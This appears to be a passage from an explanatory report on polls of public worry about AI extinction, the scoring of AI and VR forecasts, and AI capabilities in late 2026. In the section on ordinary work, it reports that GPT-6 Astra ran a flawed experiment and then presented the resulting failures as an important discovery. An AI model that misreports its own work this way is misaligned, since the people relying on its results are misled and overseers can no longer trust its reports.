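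The change also differed by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Two readings three years apart cannot show how much of the rise among liberals was due to the resignations. The amount of news coverage does not seem to explain the split, because right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones until 2024.

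Other polls had similar results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov's British branch also reported growing worry in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Concern probably rose that month, at least among people on the left, but attention rose far more.

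### Worried people with other priorities

Few people who think AI might destroy humanity treat it as their main political issue. In May and June 2026, the American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 voters. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Poll responses depend on whether people have to choose between priorities. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call every goal important, whereas the voters polled by The Argument could choose only two.

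People may give AI a low priority because they do not really believe what they tell pollsters, or because they think nobody in politics has a useful plan for it. SmarterArticles points out that in the Yahoo survey, where most people thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But people can use a technology while worrying about its effects, as drivers who worry about the climate do. The Argument's analysts warned that priorities can change suddenly. Polls did not show how much overturning the constitutional right to abortion would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had done it.

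### Experts and the public

The public expects less from AI than experts do in some respects, which is consistent with popular media having taught people to dismiss it. According to The Next Web (2026), Pew found that 73% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They wrote 71 short scenarios, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat", and each participant rated a random 15 for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when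 judging a scenario's value.

The public rates the scenarios as less likely than experts do, which fits the claim that people underrate AI. But the public also sees more risk in them, so the results do not support the claim that people find the dangers laughable. Both results are averages over scenarios mostly about ordinary life, so they are weak evidence of how either group regards superintelligence. Experts may also be wrong, and people who work on a technology have reasons to think well of it.

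Some experts are more worried than these averages suggest, but a typical poll would not show this. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. If a poll asked him whether this was likely or unlikely, he would presumably have to answer "unlikely", and would seem less worried than the 53% in the Yahoo survey.

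### Wording, panels and the missing decades

Small differences in a question can create a false trend. In February 2026 Pew found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought its development was moving too fast, and in October the Associated Press-NORC figure was 64%. Anyone who strung these together would see alarm rise and fall within a year. But Pew allowed people to answer "not sure", and 16% did. Without them, its figure would be

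63 ÷ (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

where 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% too slow. Pew's figure would then be the highest of the three, and the apparent rise between February and May would disappear.

Poll results on extinction vary even more. The share of Americans who appear to take the possibility seriously was about a quarter in The Argument's poll, 53% in Yahoo's, 63% in a poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and 73% in Quinnipiac's. Some of these questions are about likelihood and others about concern. "Concerned" is ambiguous, because people may be describing how much a real prospect troubles them or how terrible extinction would be if it happened.

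YouGov's results may also be skewed because its respondents volunteered to take online surveys, and such people may know or use AI more than others do. YouGov weights its results to match the population's age, education and voting record, but it cannot fully correct for differences it has not measured. Other pollsters choose people at random before inviting them to join a panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a panel of this kind the same core questions about AI in early 2026 and again that summer, with about 1,300 people each time. Both surveys came before the resignations, so a third could show what changed afterwards, with less doubt about whether the respondents represent the population.

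The lack of early polls is the hardest gap to fill. The oldest of these series, YouGov's British one, began in 2016, and Pew's began in 2021. None of them covers the two AI winters, the virtual reality bust or the years when critics mocked Kurzweil, which is when hype is supposed to have done much of its damage. Fast and Horvitz's study of *The New York Times* goes back to 1986, but it records what journalists wrote, which may differ from what readers thought.

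### Science fiction or a realistic prospect

On 10 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This is close to asking whether people see the idea as science fiction. However, the question is about extinction, so someone who considers superhuman AI realistic but expects humanity to survive it could still answer "unrealistic". Answers collected at the height of the excitement would also need to be compared with answers from a quieter month.

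In February 2026 Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% gave answers that Pew classed as "robots and sci-fi". In Brewer and colleagues' 2020 survey, 11% mentioned a work of science fiction. The two questions are not identical, but people who use ChatGPT every week probably no longer think of *Terminator* first.

In the earlier YouGov poll on nine possible causes of extinction, 44% of Americans considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. If a quarter of Americans will say this about an alien invasion, people can give that answer without strongly believing it, and the large percentages for AI probably include many people who have never considered how it could happen.

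## Forecasts checked against what happened

Dismissing an idea is a mistake only if the idea deserved more belief than it received. The most direct way to check this is to compare old forecasts with what happened. In the 1960s researchers expected far too much of AI, and in 2016 Goldman Sachs expected far too much of virtual reality. Since 2025 most forecasters have expected too little of AI.

### How to score a forecast

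In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). He went on to collect predictions from experts that were precise enough to check. Such a forecast names an event, a deadline and a probability. Once the result is known, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

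score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Some questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the average score is

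(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. Nobody can score a fourth question, about AI's power to persuade people, because OpenAI abolished that rating during the year.

Distant forecasts take longer to check. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, reviewed forecasts on 111 questions about AI that it had commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023 only 69 had a clear answer. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites two surveys with much longer forecasts. In one, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. In the other, the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave the same chance to artificial general intelligence by 2081. If these things happen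 in the next few years, both groups will have been far too cautious, but otherwise it may take most of the century to find out how accurate they were.

A forecast with a deadline is still hard to check if people disagree about whether the event has happened. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. But one minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought they might be ten billion times too weak. With estimates so far apart, people could argue even after 2032 about whether the forecast had come true.

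Dismissals are often harder to score than the forecasts they reject. Horgan's phrase "rapture of the geeks" has no date or probability attached, so no event could prove it wrong. Good and Vinge took more of a risk by naming dates.

### The dates that passed

The early forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI have a poor record:

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines able to replace people in every function in organisations | Well before 1985 | Wrong |
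| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | End of the 20th century | Wrong |
| Minsky, as *Life* quoted him in 1970 (he denied it): a machine with average human intelligence | 1978 | Wrong |
| Other researchers in the same article: a similar machine | 1985 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: the same event, no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | End of 2030 | Open |

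The researchers had reasons to promise a lot because they depended on a few sponsors, but the people who rejected their forecast dates were still right.

The Brier score for Good's forecast depends on what he meant by "more probable than not", which could be any probability above 50%. He would score 0.26 if he meant 51% and 0.81 if he meant 90%. A sceptic who gave the machine a 10% chance would have scored 0.01. But one question cannot show how skilled a forecaster is, because an event with a 51% chance fails to happen almost half the time.

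Good also claimed that his machine would set off an intelligence explosion, which the year 2000 did not test. This is a conditional forecast, a claim about what will follow if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such forecasts among the remaining challenges for the science of forecasting, and gives the simpler example of how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. A conditional forecast can't be checked unless its condition is met. Good's machine did not arrive, so the people who dismissed his date were right, but nobody yet knows whether those who dismissed his argument were.

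Vinge's record is mixed because he gave two time limits, and the later one has four years left. Even then, people may disagree about whether he was right, because one of his routes to the singularity was a link between people and computers so close that users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". He thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

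Later surveys of experts did better, though how much better depends on the questions. In one survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones, including folding laundry and playing the game *Angry Birds*. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their predictions and judged them "just right". Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both findings can be correct, because experts can overestimate robots and underestimate language models in the same survey.

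### Virtual reality in 2025

In early 2016, two years after Facebook agreed to buy Oculus, Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* forecast an $80 billion market by 2025, with $45 billion from headsets and $35 billion from software. In this middle scenario, companies would ship 125 million headsets a year. The other two scenarios put the total at $23 billion if people adopted the technology slowly and $182 billion if they adopted it fast.

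Actual sales fell far short. In June 2026 the research firm Omdia forecast that shipments of headsets and similar glasses would fall by 12% that year to 6.2 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta and Google push industry towards XR glasses* (2026). That implies shipments in 2025 of

6.2 million ÷ 0.88 ≈ 7 million

or about one eighteenth of what Goldman Sachs had expected.

Revenue is harder to add up, but it was probably below even the $23 billion of the slowest scenario. Auganix's *Reality Labs Burns $19 Billion in 2025 as Meta Signals No Slowdown* reports that Meta's Reality Labs division took in just under $2.21 billion in 2025 and lost $19.19 billion. IDC's *XR Market Expands 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Take Center Stage* (2026) puts Meta's share of all devices shipped in the category at 72.2%. Even if its competitors together had earned three times as much as Meta, the total would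 be less than $9 billion. This leaves out some software that other companies sold, but that software would have had to bring in more than $14 billion to make up the difference.

IDC's headline shows how changing the definition of the market could make the forecast look correct. The market it describes grew by 44.4% in 2025, but most of the devices are now smart glasses without displays. These play sound and take photographs but cannot show the wearer a virtual world. Shipments of Meta's Quest headsets fell by 42.3% in the same year.

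A more modest forecast was also too high. In 2020 Omdia said VR would remain a niche, but expected consumers to be using 45 million headsets in 2025 and to spend $4 billion that year on games and other content, according to Game Developer. Omdia's *Reality check for VR* later estimated that 21.9 million headsets were in use in 2024 and that spending on content was $904 million. Omdia expected that spending to reach only $1.3 billion by 2029. People who doubted the 2016 VR forecasts were therefore right about the market, whether they had studied the headsets or just disliked the hype.

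### Forecasts of AI since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. If company leaders said something would happen in six months, he wrote, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months.

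Todd's clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best AI would solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion. But overall, events had moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end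 of 2026 may prove too high.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the standard of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few to predict such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Events showed this dismissal to be wrong in little more than a year.

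Todd gave two reasons for his own errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how test scores rise. When steady progress doubles a low score at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose that a model scores 2% and its score doubles five times:

2% → 4% → 8% → 16% → 32% → 64%

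Someone who saw the first rise and added two points each time would predict only 12%. The doubling has to slow as scores approach 100%, but by then this linear forecast is far too low.

Todd's conclusion depends partly on which questions he counted. Most were about test scores and revenue, which grew unusually fast. The errors are also less independent than they seem, because a general increase in the pace of AI makes forecasts of mathematics, programming and sales all too low. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

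The survey of 421 people gives a more varied picture for 2025:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
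| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts for the tests of ability were roughly right or too cautious, except on software repairs, and they underestimated revenue by almost half, though critics would probably have suspected them of believing the hype. They overestimated public concern, perhaps because people who think about AI all day exaggerate how much others do. Epoch AI also found that those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a good forecast for one year is little evidence about who is right on when such machines will arrive.

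A different choice of forecasts reverses the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions". By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site selects predictions for being loud, and it grades a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does. Company leaders could miss most of their deadlines even if their forecasts were only slightly early, as Todd found.

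### What AI can do in late 2026

AI now matches or beats leading specialists at some kinds of intellectual work. It has solved open problems in mathematics and become good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which a model that anyone can download built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

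Results on ordinary work are weaker. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing charts, writing short reports and planning research. Each model received about the same information as a new employee and had one attempt, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which appeared in November, Hong (2026) then tested those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that led its general index of ability.

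Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or returned every one of these pieces of work. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that two-thirds of the job is automated. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output too strictly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. The researchers had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first attempt.

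Epoch AI is a single employer with high standards, but a test on freelance projects had a similar result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges found Fable 5 did 15.8% of the projects at least as well as a paid professional, up from 2.5% for the best model at the test's launch.

Good's argument depends most on whether AI can improve AI, and the evidence for this is also partial. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that Fable wrote a GPU kernel (a small program that controls how a graphics chip does its calculations) that ran 18.71 times as fast as an already optimised version. The best earlier attempt, by another Claude model, reached 14.4 times. AI developers need such programs to train and run their models, and Clark called the result the start of a loop of self-improvement. He co-founded Anthropic, which makes Fable,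 so he has an interest in this reading. Speeding up a program is also a well-defined task with a score. GPT-6 Astra failed at other parts of research, such as choosing which experiment to run and noticing that it had gone wrong.

The evidence so far differs for Eden's three components of a singularity. AI has matched or passed the best people in some fields, above all mathematics, but superintelligence means exceeding them in nearly every field. Acceleration has better support. Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's general index of ability than the earlier trend predicted, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At least part of that growth comes from companies buying more chips rather than from machines designing better machines. There has been no break in history of the kind Vinge described, and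 people can still follow what AI is doing and find its mistakes.

Many critics were wrong to believe in 2014 that AI would remain a set of narrow tools, but right to doubt that superintelligence would arrive by 2026.

### Hype and the direction of the error

Excitement surrounded the forecasts that proved too high, but also some that proved too low. In January 2016, Next TV's *Virtual Reality's $182 Billion Future* said that forecasts from Goldman Sachs and the consultancy Deloitte were "escalating the hype about VR". Its own headline used the highest of Goldman's three scenarios. In March 2025, readers accused Todd of repeating the hype of AI company leaders when he argued in an article that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. Several of the article's figures turned out to be too low.

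Discounting every excited forecast would have helped in the 1960s and in 2016 but done harm in 2025. These records are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often hype accompanies each kind of error. But they give no reason to treat hype as strong evidence in either direction.

The amount of relevant data may matter more. Epoch AI suggests that its forecasters did better on test scores than on real-world effects partly because they had better data to extrapolate from. Goldman Sachs had few sales of modern headsets to work with, so it compared VR with smartphones and tablets. Even its middle scenario, which assumed that people would adopt headsets far more slowly than those devices, was about eighteen times too high.

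Forecasters have even less to extrapolate from when predicting an intelligence explosion. Hanson's 1998 objection depends on whether each improvement is harder than the last, which nobody can measure because no AI has yet designed its successor without people.
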